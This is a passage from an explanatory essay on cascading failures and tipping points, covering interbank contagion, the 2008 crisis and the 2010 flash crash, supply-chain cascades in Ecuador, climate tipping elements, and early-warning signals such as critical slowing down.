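Here d is the highest chance that any bank's own investments wipe out its equity, and b is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other banks. The estimate of b from data on large European banks is 0.43. If d is 1%, the network adds at most 1.75%. Even if each unit of unpaid debt destroys half a unit more, the limit is 4.2%.

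These figures are averages for fairly calm conditions. In a crisis, d might be 10%, and the formula would then allow an increase of up to 17.5%. The proof also excludes heavy-tailed shocks and covers only losses from unpaid debts, not those from fire sales or withdrawals. Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Cross border interbank contagion in the European banking sector*, likewise find that losses from contagion are small on average but extreme in rare cases.

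The exact pattern of loans between banks may matter less than network models imply. *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021) compared the risk in a real interbank market with the risk expected from the banks' balance sheets alone. The two were usually compatible for the market as a whole. Banks' equity and their total lending to one another may therefore be better indicators of overall risk than who lends to whom.

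### Which channels mattered in 2008?

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. According to Glasserman and Young's survey, the most significant direct consequence was the liquidation of the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that held some of Lehman's debt. Money-market funds take savers' cash and lend it out for short periods, and they were a major source of loans to banks and companies. Investors then rushed to withdraw from other money-market funds, including some that had lent nothing to Lehman. Lenders began to hoard cash, and by the end of the week the US Treasury had to guarantee the funds.

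One default started this sequence, but fear and withdrawals carried it further. Upper describes a study that found a similar pattern after a cooperative bank failed in India. Depositors withdrew more from banks that had lent more to the failed one. A loan between banks can thus spread a crisis even if the loss on it is too small to make the lender insolvent.

The insurance company AIG came closest to starting a cascade of defaults. It had promised several large banks that it would cover their losses on pools of mortgages and other assets if those losses passed a set level. In many cases the losses never reached that level, but as the assets deteriorated, AIG's promises became more valuable and the banks demanded collateral to match. Those demands brought AIG down, and the US government then provided the money to pay the banks. An official inquiry concluded that AIG's collapse could otherwise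 have caused "cascading losses and collapses throughout the financial system."

AIG's losses were *mark-to-market* losses, meaning they came from changes in market prices before anyone had defaulted. Across the crisis as a whole, about two-thirds of the losses from trading partners' worsening credit came from falling valuations and only a third from defaults, according to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards.

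Part of the damage came from shared investments rather than contagion. Many banks had bought the same kinds of mortgage securities, so they weakened together, much as data centres with the same equipment left the grid together. The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is a purer example. Hundreds of these small lenders failed, at an estimated cost of $160 billion, although they owed one another almost nothing. Rising interest rates had hurt all of them, and many had lent in the same regional property market.

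In 2008, withdrawals of funding and falling prices caused most of the observable damage, and shared bad investments left many banks too weak to withstand them. The role of direct defaults is harder to judge because governments rescued almost every important institution that was about to fail, so we never saw how far defaults would have spread on their own. AIG is the best reason to think they could have spread far.

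### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The collapse began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-Minis to offset the risk of shares it already owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used an algorithm that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The timeline below comes mainly from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official investigation.

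| Time (New York, afternoon) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts. Investors trading for longer-term reasons, including this one, sell about 80,000 in all, while others like them buy about 50,000 |
| About 2:45 | A second shortage of buyers begins, in individual shares |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard halts E-Mini trading for five seconds. Orders to buy SPY, a fund that follows the same index, have fallen to a quarter of their morning level |
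| After the pause | The E-Mini starts to recover, and then SPY |
| 2:51 | The algorithm stops selling |

Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers wanted. Short-term traders had to take the rest. Many of them were high-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and resell very quickly, and they soon began to sell aggressively too. Their sales to one another raised trading volume, although no lasting buyer had appeared. The algorithm sold faster as volume rose because its designers had used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. This created a positive feedback.

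The fall spread to individual shares partly because other traders withdrew. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, describes how traders in shares and funds withdrew when they saw the prices of those shares and funds diverge from the E-Mini's. Firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent some of those orders to the exchanges instead, which added to the selling there. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points. It ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

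The large sale cannot explain the crash by itself. If the algorithm completed its order, it sold about 40,000 contracts in the six minutes after the pause, more than it had sold in the thirteen minutes before, yet prices rose throughout. The market could absorb those later sales because more buyers were willing to trade.

The quick recovery suggests that the low prices were not a second stable state. Unlike murky water in a lake, very low share prices do not maintain themselves, because they tend to attract buyers, and the companies behind the shares were worth about as much at 2:46 as at 2:30. In terms of the earlier models, this was a violent cascade with little or no hysteresis.

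Other market crashes do lasting damage. In August 2007, many hedge funds that traded by similar mathematical rules suffered large losses together when some had to sell and the algorithms of others sold too. The abnormal price movements lasted only a few days, but some of the funds closed. A crash becomes much harder to reverse if it lasts long enough to bankrupt firms, because they do not come back when prices recover.

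### A whole economy of suppliers

A company that loses a supplier may have to cut its own production, which leaves its customers short and its other suppliers with fewer orders. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, modelled such cascades in Ecuador. They used tax records for 2015 to reconstruct a network of 86,385 firms and about 3.4 million links between buyers and suppliers. They then calculated what share of its total production the country would lose if particular firms failed.

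Their main question was whether two failures together can do more damage than the same two failures separately. They measured this with an amplification factor:

amplification factor = loss when the firms fail together / sum of the losses when each fails alone

A factor of 1 means that the damage adds up. In DebtRank, a widely used measure of contagion between banks, the factor can never exceed 1. DebtRank represents mark-to-market losses. If bank A loses 40% of its equity, its lenders write down their loans to A by 40%, so a lender whose loan to A was worth half its own equity loses 20% of that equity. That lender passes on its loss in the same way, but each bank does so only once, and no bank can lose more than all its equity. The final score is the share of all banks' equity lost. Two failing banks often harm the same lenders, so their joint damage is at most the sum of their separate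 damages.

This is true of DebtRank but not of all financial contagion. In the eleven-bank example above, one failure brings down no other bank, but three failures together bring down all the rest.

In the model for Ecuador, one pair of firms had an amplification factor of 257. Their separate failures would reduce national production by a combined 0.36%, while their joint failure would reduce it by about 94%. Both firms repaired metal products, and one had 94.3% of its industry's sales and the other 2.4%.

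The reason lies in how the model treats substitutes. It assumes that customers can easily replace a supplier that is small compared with the rest of its industry. When a supplier fails completely, the model multiplies the direct effect on each customer by

replacement difficulty = the failed supplier's former sales / sales of the firms in its industry that are still producing

up to a maximum of 1. If the small repair firm fails alone, the rest of the industry is about 40 times its size, so a customer that depended on it for an essential service loses only about 2.5% of its production. If the large firm fails too, just 3.3% of the industry is left. The small firm had been almost three-quarters as big as that remainder, and the same customer now loses about 74%.

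In the model, the failure of any one of 64 firms would by itself stop more than 80% of national production, and one of the small firm's customers was among those 64. The large repair firm only had to be an alternative supplier for that customer, not a current one.

The two firms can be in different industries. In one pair, the failure of a boiler manufacturer reduced the output of the soft-drink industry by 27%, and the second firm accounted for 60% of that industry's sales. Enough substitutes remained after either failure alone, but not after both. This kind of interaction occurred in 17 of the 32 most destructive pairs. Like spare capacity on power lines, spare suppliers prevent a cascade until too few are left.

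### Why random sampling missed the dangerous pairs

Fialkowski and colleagues first tested two million random pairs. Only 2,836 of them, or 0.14%, had an amplification factor above four, and nearly all of those did very little damage in total. None of the sampled pairs that would reduce national production by at least 1% had a factor above two.

The sample missed the dangerous pairs because there are so few of them. After the researchers set aside 95 firms that were already very dangerous alone, about 3.7 billion possible pairs remained. They eventually found about 30 pairs whose failure would destroy more than 80% of production. A random sample of two million pairs has less than a 2% chance of including any of those 30.

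The researchers found these combinations by simulating the failure of hundreds of firms at once. A group of 500 firms contains almost 125,000 pairs, so 100,000 random groups gave each pair about a 97% chance of appearing together at least once. When a group's failure caused at least three times the total damage its members caused by failing separately, the researchers removed each firm in turn to see which ones were responsible. They found 86 strongly amplified pairs and 74 sets of three to five firms. The search covers larger sets much less thoroughly, so more of them probably exist. Data from 2010 gave similar results, and three of the pairs appeared in both years.

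Because such pairs are so rare, amplification increases the average damage from two random failures by only 0.71%. That average is a poor guide when failures are not random. An earthquake or a trade embargo can hit many firms in one industry or region together, and an attacker could choose a pair deliberately. Glasserman and Young's figure of 1.75% for banks has the same weakness, because a few combinations can be catastrophic even when the average increase is small.

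The 94% figure is much less certain than the basic mechanism. The network comes from real transactions, but the cascades are simulated. The model estimates replaceability from market shares and does not simulate firms finding new suppliers. It also leaves out imports, stockpiles and price changes. All of these could reduce the damage, for instance if an important firm outbid others for a scarce part. On the other hand, the records show each firm's industry but not its products. Two firms in the same industry may make different things, so replacing one with the other could be harder than the model assumes.

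The model has no timescale either. Fialkowski and colleagues think the largest cascades might take months to unfold, in which case they regard their results as an upper limit on the damage. Firms would then have a chance to find other suppliers, while the operators in Spain and Switzerland had no such chance with their power lines.

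## Do ecosystems and the climate tip, and can one tip another?

Shallow lakes are among the best-documented ecosystems that appear to have two stable states, but ecologists disagree about how many lakes really do. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In some lakes, such as Lake Veluwe, each state sustains itself because plants keep the water clear and murky water prevents plants from growing. In other data, algae increase in proportion to nutrients over periods of several years, with no sign of a second state. Some lakes also swing regularly between clear and murky. Their plants clear the water but help nutrients build up, until phosphorus released from the sediment ends the plants' dominance. These lakes change without any change in outside conditions, so finding one clear in one decade and murky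 in the next does not show that either state is stable.

### Telling a tipping point from a steep response

One way to tell the difference is to reverse the pressure and see whether the system recovers late, as Lake Veluwe did. But a late recovery can mislead if the pressure hasn't actually fallen. Mud can release stored phosphorus for years after a town cleans up its sewage, so researchers need to compare the lake's condition at equal levels of phosphorus in the water rather than equal inflows.

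Another test is to disturb the system briefly, as in the experiments that removed fish from murky lakes. If the water stays clear after the fish have returned, the lake probably has a second stable state.

Researchers often study systems too large to experiment on by comparing many places under similar conditions. In the tropics, forest and savannah both occur at intermediate levels of rainfall. Grass grows quickly in the open and feeds fires that kill young trees, whereas a closed canopy shades out the grass and suppresses fire. This is good but not conclusive evidence for two stable states, since two places with the same rainfall may differ in soil or in how much forest people have cleared. Krueger and colleagues say the existence of two stable states here is disputed. They also point out that several pressures act together, so the rainfall at which forest becomes savannah depends on fire,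 soil and clearing. A single critical level of rainfall may not exist even if the forest can tip.

### Thousands of experiments and few thresholds

If thresholds are common, pooling many studies might reveal them. In a reply to critics, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2021) defended their 2020 synthesis of 36 meta-analyses, which contained 4,601 measured effects of warming, fertiliser, fishing, habitat loss and other pressures. Each effect compared a disturbed ecosystem with an undisturbed one.

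In 23 of the 36 data sets, the response changed as the pressure increased, but the data showed little sign of thresholds. If similar ecosystems tip at roughly similar pressures, their responses should become more varied around those pressures, because some have tipped and others have not. Only three data sets fitted this pattern: those on how land use affects mammals, how warming affects corals, and how fertiliser affects the respiration of microbes. If ecosystems have two stable states, their responses should also form two clusters, but none of the data sets showed this.

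Pooling data can hide thresholds, though. If 100 lakes each turn murky at a different nutrient level, spread evenly between 50 and 150 units, ten are murky at 60 units and fifty at 100. Average murkiness rises in a straight line even though each lake changes abruptly. In perfect data, the clear and murky lakes would still form two visible clusters, but when the researchers tried their methods on artificial data, moderate noise made the test for clusters fail.

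Critics made much the same objection, and pointed to the many thresholds that ecologists have documented in individual ecosystems. They also argued that knowing a threshold exists helps even if nobody knows where it is. In experiments with fishing communities in Colombia, that knowledge was enough for participants to avoid crossing one. Hillebrand and colleagues agreed that managers can set tolerable limits with or without tipping points, but worried about the politics, because people tend to use up whatever a limit allows. The synthesis had also found large responses to even very small pressures, so pressure that stays below a supposed threshold may still do considerable damage.

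I think the critics are right that the synthesis does not count against the findings from Lake Veluwe, where researchers followed one lake through a collapse and a recovery. But it gives reason to doubt that we can find one safe level of fertiliser or warming for ecosystems in general.

### Feedbacks in ice and forest

Tipping elements are large parts of the Earth system that might tip, such as ice sheets. Researchers cannot run controlled experiments on them, so claims about them rest on physical feedbacks, computer models and traces of past climates.

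The surface of the Greenland Ice Sheet is cold partly because it is high. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Past some level of warming, snowfall can no longer replace the lost ice, and the ice sheet continues to shrink even if the climate stops warming.

Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on ground that is below sea level and, in places, slopes downward toward the interior. There, when warm seawater melts the edge of the grounded ice, the edge retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows into the sea faster. This causes further retreat. Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, cite studies suggesting that this process may already have begun around the Amundsen Sea.

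In the Amazon, trees return rainwater to the air, and winds carry it to other parts of the forest. Losing trees in one region therefore dries others. Krueger and colleagues find limited evidence that the whole forest has a single tipping point, and the observational evidence for tipping comes only from particular areas. Local losses could still spread by reducing rainfall elsewhere. If specially adapted trees died out, replacements might take hundreds or thousands of years to evolve or become established.

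### At what temperature?

The estimated ranges for the thresholds are wide and have changed. The table compares the ranges that Wunderling and colleagues took from earlier literature with those in a 2022 reassessment by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues. All are in degrees Celsius of global warming above pre-industrial levels.

| Tipping element | Range used by Wunderling and colleagues | 2022 best estimate | 2022 range |
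|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland Ice Sheet | 0.8–3.2 | 1.5 | 0.8–3.0 |
| West Antarctic Ice Sheet | 0.8–5.5 | 1.5 | 1.0–3.0 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 3.5–6.0 | 4.0 | 1.4–8.0 |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5–4.5 | 3.5 | 2.0–6.0 |

The range for West Antarctica narrowed, while the range for the Atlantic overturning became more than twice as wide. The Amazon figures leave out deforestation. Krueger and colleagues note that deforestation and warming each lower the threshold for the other, so a forest that people are also clearing could tip at a lower temperature than the table lists.

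These ranges are experts' judgements based on incomplete evidence. They do not mean that every temperature in the range is equally likely, or that warming below it is safe.

### Have coral reefs already tipped?

Corals get most of their food from algae that live inside them. In very warm water they expel the algae, turn white, and starve if the heat lasts too long. Seaweed can then cover the dead reef and make it harder for young corals to settle.

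Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues (2025), in *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, concluded that warm-water reefs were already crossing their tipping point. They estimated that point at about 1.2 °C of warming (range 1.0 to 1.5 °C), and the world had already warmed by about 1.4 °C. In their view, reefs will not survive on any meaningful scale unless warming falls to 1.2 °C and eventually to 1 °C or less.

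Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs were declining but disagreed about how final the decline was. He pointed to evidence that corals can adapt, and thought some reefs could remain viable even at 2 °C of warming.

Part of the disagreement is about what a tipping point would look like in coral reefs. Heatwaves could destroy most reefs by coming too often for corals to recover in between. That would be a disaster, but it would not require a second stable state, and reefs could regrow once the water cooled. If seaweed keeps corals out, cooling alone might not be enough for reefs to recover. Mass bleaching shows that heat kills corals, but finding out how much of the loss would sustain itself requires observing reefs during cooler years, with and without seaweed.

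### From Greenland to the Amazon

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. Salt helps the water sink, so the salt the current carries north helps keep it going. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salt, which weakens the sinking and so reduces the supply of salt. If Greenland lost enough ice quickly enough, the meltwater could in principle push the circulation past its threshold.

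A weaker circulation would carry less heat north, and the belt of heavy tropical rain would probably shift south. According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, this could reduce rainfall over South America and hasten the death of the Amazon rainforest. The carbon released would then add to global warming and might destabilise West Antarctica.

The link to the Amazon is less certain than that sequence suggests. Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra (2025), in *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon*, explain that the northern forest would get less rain but the southern forest would get more. The southern forest also contributes most to the moisture that falls again as rain, so a wetter south might stabilise the Amazon as a whole. The wet season could also become drier and the dry season wetter, and nobody yet knows how that would affect the trees.

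To estimate how likely the second step is, they joined simple models of the Atlantic and of tree cover. They took the relationship between the strength of the Atlantic circulation and rainfall in the Amazon from a large climate model. In the combined model, random variations in fresh water could shut the circulation down, and random wildfires could destroy forest. Because such events are rare, ordinary simulations would use most of their computing time on centuries in which nothing happened. The researchers instead used an algorithm that concentrates on the simulations closest to a collapse and corrects for this when it calculates the probability.

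In the model, a shift to degraded forest in north-west Brazil within 200 years was very unlikely. It happened only after the Atlantic circulation had collapsed, when drier conditions allowed extreme wildfires. This supports the idea that one system can tip the other, but suggests that a collapse of the circulation is far from certain to tip the forest. The low probability applies to a world without further warming or deforestation, since the model held average Atlantic conditions constant and let only chance events trigger a collapse. It also counted temporary shutdowns of the circulation as collapses.

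The first link is more worrying because Greenland's ice changes slowly and the circulation can respond much faster. Ritchie and colleagues give the pair as an example of tipping spreading from a slow system to a faster one, the order in which it spreads most easily. If the link is weak enough, though, the circulation would not tip.

### Dominoes in 3.7 million simulations

Wunderling and colleagues studied four elements together: the two ice sheets, the Atlantic overturning and the Amazon. Each follows the same kind of tipping equation as the lake, with warming as the stress. On its own, an element tips when warming reaches its threshold, at which point the stress is 0.385. The other elements add or remove stress according to

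extra stress = d × s × (x + 1) / 10

where x is the state of the element exerting the influence. It is about −1 before tipping, so the extra stress is close to zero, and slightly above 1 afterwards. The strength of the particular link is s, and d sets the strength of all the links together.

For example, if the Atlantic overturning has a threshold of 4 °C, d is 0.1, and s is 10 (the highest value allowed for the link from Greenland), Greenland adds a stress of about 0.22 once it has tipped. Warming then has to supply only the remaining 0.17, which it does at about 1.8 °C. A value of d near the bottom of the range can therefore greatly reduce the warming needed for tipping if the link is strong.

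Nobody knows the true values, so the researchers tried many. They combined 81 levels of warming, from 0 to 8 °C, with 51 values of d, from 0 to 1. They ran 900 versions of the model for each combination, which made about 3.7 million simulations in all. The 900 versions came from 100 random draws of the thresholds and link strengths, each tried in nine networks, because each of two links might be stabilising, destabilising or absent.

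With warming of up to 2 °C, at least one element tipped in 61% of the simulations, and two or more tipped in a cascade in 39%. The 39% figure depends heavily on the assumed strength of the interactions.

| Highest value of d included | One element tips | Two or more tip together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 5% |

The total stays at about 61% in every row, largely because of the thresholds the researchers assumed. Half of Greenland's threshold range and about a quarter of West Antarctica's lie below 2 °C, so if both thresholds are drawn at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one is below 2 °C, even without interactions. The same calculation for all four elements with the 2022 ranges gives about 79%. The simulations are more informative about what happens after the first element tips, but the answer ranges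 from 5% to 39% depending on a number that nobody has measured.

Greenland started up to 65% of the cascades, West Antarctica 23% and the Atlantic overturning 13%. The Atlantic more often passed a cascade on, because it has links to all the other elements. When the Amazon was part of a cascade, it always tipped last. These roles also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The ice sheets tend to tip first because their thresholds are lower, and the Amazon cannot start a cascade because the model gives it no influence on the other elements.

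Some links make tipping less likely. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would help preserve Greenland's ice by reducing the heat that reaches it. In the simulations, interactions therefore tended to raise Greenland's threshold but lowered the others. At the strongest coupling, the average threshold fell by 2.75 °C for the Atlantic, 1.2 °C for West Antarctica and 0.5 °C for the Amazon. Melting in West Antarctica could either strengthen or weaken the Atlantic circulation, because several processes have opposing effects.

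The link strengths come from an expert survey published in 2009. The experts judged, for instance, that the collapse of Greenland's ice could make a collapse of the Atlantic circulation up to ten times as likely, and that a collapse of the circulation could make the loss of Greenland's ice as little as a tenth as likely. Wunderling and colleagues used these numbers to set s, the strength of a physical push. A tenfold change in probability does not translate directly into a push ten times as strong, so the survey is better evidence for which links matter than for how large their effects are. As of 2021, the researchers knew of no comparable survey that was more recent.

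They present the model as a source of hypotheses for more detailed models to test, and the 39% is not a forecast. Each simulation also holds the warming constant for at least 98,000 years so that even the slowest element has time to settle. One element may tip thousands of years after another. *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* (2024), a later review of the evidence, concludes more cautiously that cascades cannot be ruled out over centuries to millennia at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, or over shorter periods above 2 °C.

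### Is "tipping point" the right term?

A process that takes thousands of years may look sudden in a geological record but very slow to people living through it. Wunderling and colleagues assumed in their model that, at 4 °C of warming, tipping would take 4,900 years for Greenland, 2,400 for West Antarctica, 300 for the Atlantic circulation and 50 for the Amazon. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about seven metres, which over 4,900 years averages about 1.5 millimetres a year, less than half the current rate of sea-level rise from all causes. But a few decades of emissions could commit the world to thousands of years of rising seas.

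Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the term hides such differences. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but not abrupt on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice, the first climate tipping point scientists proposed, appears to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. Other writers have applied the term to electric cars, food waste and migration. Kopp and colleagues doubt that one concept can explain much about all of these.

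They also question whether the Atlantic circulation has a threshold in the usual sense. In some climate models, it collapses in one simulation and survives in another with identical greenhouse gas emissions, so no single level of emissions separates safety from collapse. This is a good reason not to treat a threshold as a safe limit, but a threshold may still exist, since noise can tip a system before it reaches one.

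They also object on practical grounds that policymakers cannot easily base a target on a threshold that might be anywhere between 1.4 and 8 °C. There is also little evidence that warnings about tipping points lead people to act. In one experiment, people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. Kopp and colleagues expect floods, fires and heatwaves to create more political opportunities, because people can see them happening.

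Supporters of the concept still use it in policy. In *From Peril to Prosperity* (2025), a brief for leaders at that year's UN climate conference, Lenton and Milkoreit warn that warming will soon pass 1.5 °C and enter a danger zone for several tipping points. Researchers have also responded to the criticism by tightening the definition. Krueger and colleagues contrast the 2008 definition, which allows gradual change, with one from 2026 that requires a feedback, a threshold and a lasting change. They add that abrupt changes and tipping points can each occur without the other.

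The stricter definition addresses the complaint about food waste better than the complaint about policy. It would still cover both Greenland's ice, which could take millennia to disappear, and the Atlantic circulation, which could fail within a few generations. Governments would need to prepare for these in very different ways, so a warning about either should include how long the change is expected to take as well as the threshold.

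## Can a coming collapse be detected in advance?

Nobody can yet calculate the warming at which the Atlantic circulation would collapse, so some researchers look for signs in its behaviour that it is nearing a threshold. The best-known sign is *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears certain tipping points. In principle, an analyst can detect this slowing without knowing where the threshold is.

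### Why recovery slows

In the lake equation, dx/dt = a + x − x³, a small displacement from the lower equilibrium shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1. This recovery rate is 2.0 when the stress, a, is zero, and falls to zero when a reaches the threshold of 0.385. In the landscape picture, the valley floor flattens as the valley gets shallower, so the ball rolls back more slowly.

Researchers can rarely push an ocean and time its recovery, but weather and other natural disturbances push it constantly. Its displacement at any moment is what remains of all the past pushes. If each push fades slowly, more of them pile up and the fluctuations get larger. Successive readings also become more alike, because the system changes less between them. For weak random noise, the two effects are

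variance ≈ ε / recovery rate

correlation between successive readings ≈ e^(−recovery rate × time between readings)

where ε is the strength of the noise, as in Kramers' law. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The correlation is close to 0 when one reading says nothing about the next and close to 1 when the next is almost the same.

| Stress a | Recovery rate | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance relative to a = 0 | Correlation of readings one time unit apart |
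|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

To look for these changes, an analyst takes a window of data, perhaps 50 years long, and subtracts any steady trend so that it doesn't count as fluctuation. They then calculate the variance and the correlation, move the window forward by one reading, and repeat. A short window gives erratic results, while a long one blurs recent changes. Slowing down makes the results more erratic, because a window of fixed length then contains fewer independent fluctuations. With a window of 100 time units, the typical error in the variance is about 10% at a = 0 but 32% at a = 0.38.

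### Yeast and a lake

*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) tested the theory on yeast. Yeast cells break down table sugar outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on what its neighbours release. Dense populations therefore grow well, and very sparse ones may die out. Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution and discarded the rest. Moving a smaller fraction brought the population closer to collapse.

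The researchers first located the tipping point. When they diluted the yeast by a factor of 500 to 1,600 each day, a population could survive or die out depending on its starting density. At higher dilutions it always died out. They then tracked at least 46 replicate populations for five days at fixed dilutions. Nearer the tipping point, the standard deviation of population density more than doubled, and the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. Fluctuations began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, well before the tipping point. A one-day dose of salt killed populations near the tipping point but not those far from it.

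This is strong evidence that critical slowing down occurs before a real tipping point in a living system, but weaker evidence that anyone could forecast a collapse in the wild, where a manager has one fishery instead of 46 and conditions keep changing.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, came closer to field conditions by experimenting on a whole lake. It held mostly small, plankton-eating fish and 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 42 more bass during 2008 and 2009 and left a nearby lake, where bass already dominated, unchanged for comparison. The added bass set off a burst of breeding, the small fish declined, and by late summer 2010 the two lakes had become similar.

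Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. The researchers calculated warning signals from the previous 28 days of daily readings. At times in 2009 and early 2010, the variance was much higher in the altered lake than in the reference lake, and the recovery rate was close to zero. Both lakes had the same weather, so weather is unlikely to explain these signals.

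These signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete, but the food web was already reorganising when they appeared. The experiment did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have stopped the shift. Carpenter and colleagues also designed the experiment to make detection as easy as possible, with a slow change, frequent measurements and a reference lake. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter accepts that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

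### A date for the Atlantic

The Atlantic has no equivalent of a reference lake for comparison, and instruments have monitored its overturning circulation continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting even a decline takes 29 to 67 years of these measurements.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute for direct measurements of the circulation. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the global average sea temperature. In 50-year windows, both the variance and the correlation between successive values rose above their normal range in about 1970 and stayed there.

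They then estimated when the circulation would tip. Near a threshold like the one in the lake equation, the square of the recovery rate is roughly proportional to the remaining distance to the threshold. If the stress rises steadily, a straight line fitted to the squared rates should therefore reach zero at about the time of tipping. In the lake equation, a line through the squared rates at a = 0 and a = 0.30 puts the threshold at 0.367, close to the true 0.385. For the Atlantic, this approach gave 2057. A second method, which fitted the tipping equation directly to the temperatures, gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

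That interval is valid only if the temperatures represent the circulation and the equation describes it. Subtracting global warming once instead of twice moves the second estimate from 2065 to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen preferred to subtract it twice because this best matched a reconstruction of the circulation between 1957 and 2004, which shows a decline. The published interval also differs from the one in an earlier draft, which was 2034 to 2128.

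Other researchers doubt that temperature can stand in for the strength of the circulation. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) points out that temperature fluctuations have grown in some parts of the North Atlantic and shrunk in others nearby. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened at all. If it hasn't, the reconstruction behind the 2065 estimate may be wrong, although a circulation can become less resilient without becoming much weaker. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that changes in the number of measurements, and in how researchers fill the gaps, add too much uncertainty for anyone to extrapolate a date.

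The equation is also open to question. Lohmann built a simple model in which water sinks in two regions of the North Atlantic. The sinking can stop in one region before the other, and a warning signal may not show whether a partial or a full collapse is coming. In this model, different measurements give different trends, and they follow the equation only very close to a tipping point. Any predicted date therefore depends heavily on what the researcher measures.

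*Predicting tipping points* describes simple Atlantic models in which the recovery rate, not its square, is proportional to the remaining distance to the tipping point. Extending the same straight line through the squared rates would then predict collapse in less than half the time actually left.

Climate models give mixed evidence about how much warning to expect. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in one simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that, in another simulation, results from the usual indicators depended on the period analysed. The paper proposed tracking the fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern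 edge of the Atlantic. By that measure, the real circulation is heading toward tipping.

*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also concludes that a threshold is getting closer. However, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that none of the newest climate models in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's last full assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century. These findings are compatible, because a system can approach a threshold and still be far from it. Together they are a good reason to take a collapse seriously, but not to plan around 2057 or 2065.

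### Collapses without warnings

Critical slowing down happens when changing conditions weaken a system's tendency to return to its current state. If chance fluctuations push the system into a different state while conditions stay the same, its recovery rate doesn't change beforehand, so there is no slowing to detect.

Even when stress is rising, the variance can grow much less than the risk of a jump. With the noise level used earlier for the lake equation (ε = 0.025), raising the stress from 0 to 0.2 cuts the average wait for a random jump from 98,000 time units to 150, but the variance rises by only half. The variance becomes ten times as large at a stress of 0.38, but a system with this much noise would usually have jumped long before then.

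Rate-induced tipping can be too quick to detect. Suppose the sliding landscape described earlier is at rest, then suddenly starts moving at a speed of 0.40, just above the critical speed. Before then, the system recovers from disturbances at its normal rate of 2.0. It then reaches the other valley about 20 time units after the landscape starts moving, only a fifth of a 100-unit window.

A signal may also exist but not show up in the chosen measurement. Suppose a reading is the sum of two independent fluctuations. One comes from the part of the system that is slowing down, and its variance rises from 1 to 2.3. The other comes from a stable part, and its variance stays at 20. The total variance rises only 6%, from 21 to 22.3, which is easy to miss. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that stable parts of a system can hide the signal in this way, and warns against treating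 the absence of a signal as evidence of safety.

*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* explains that when one system drives another and only the driven system is close to tipping, measurements of the driver will show no warning.

### Warnings without collapses

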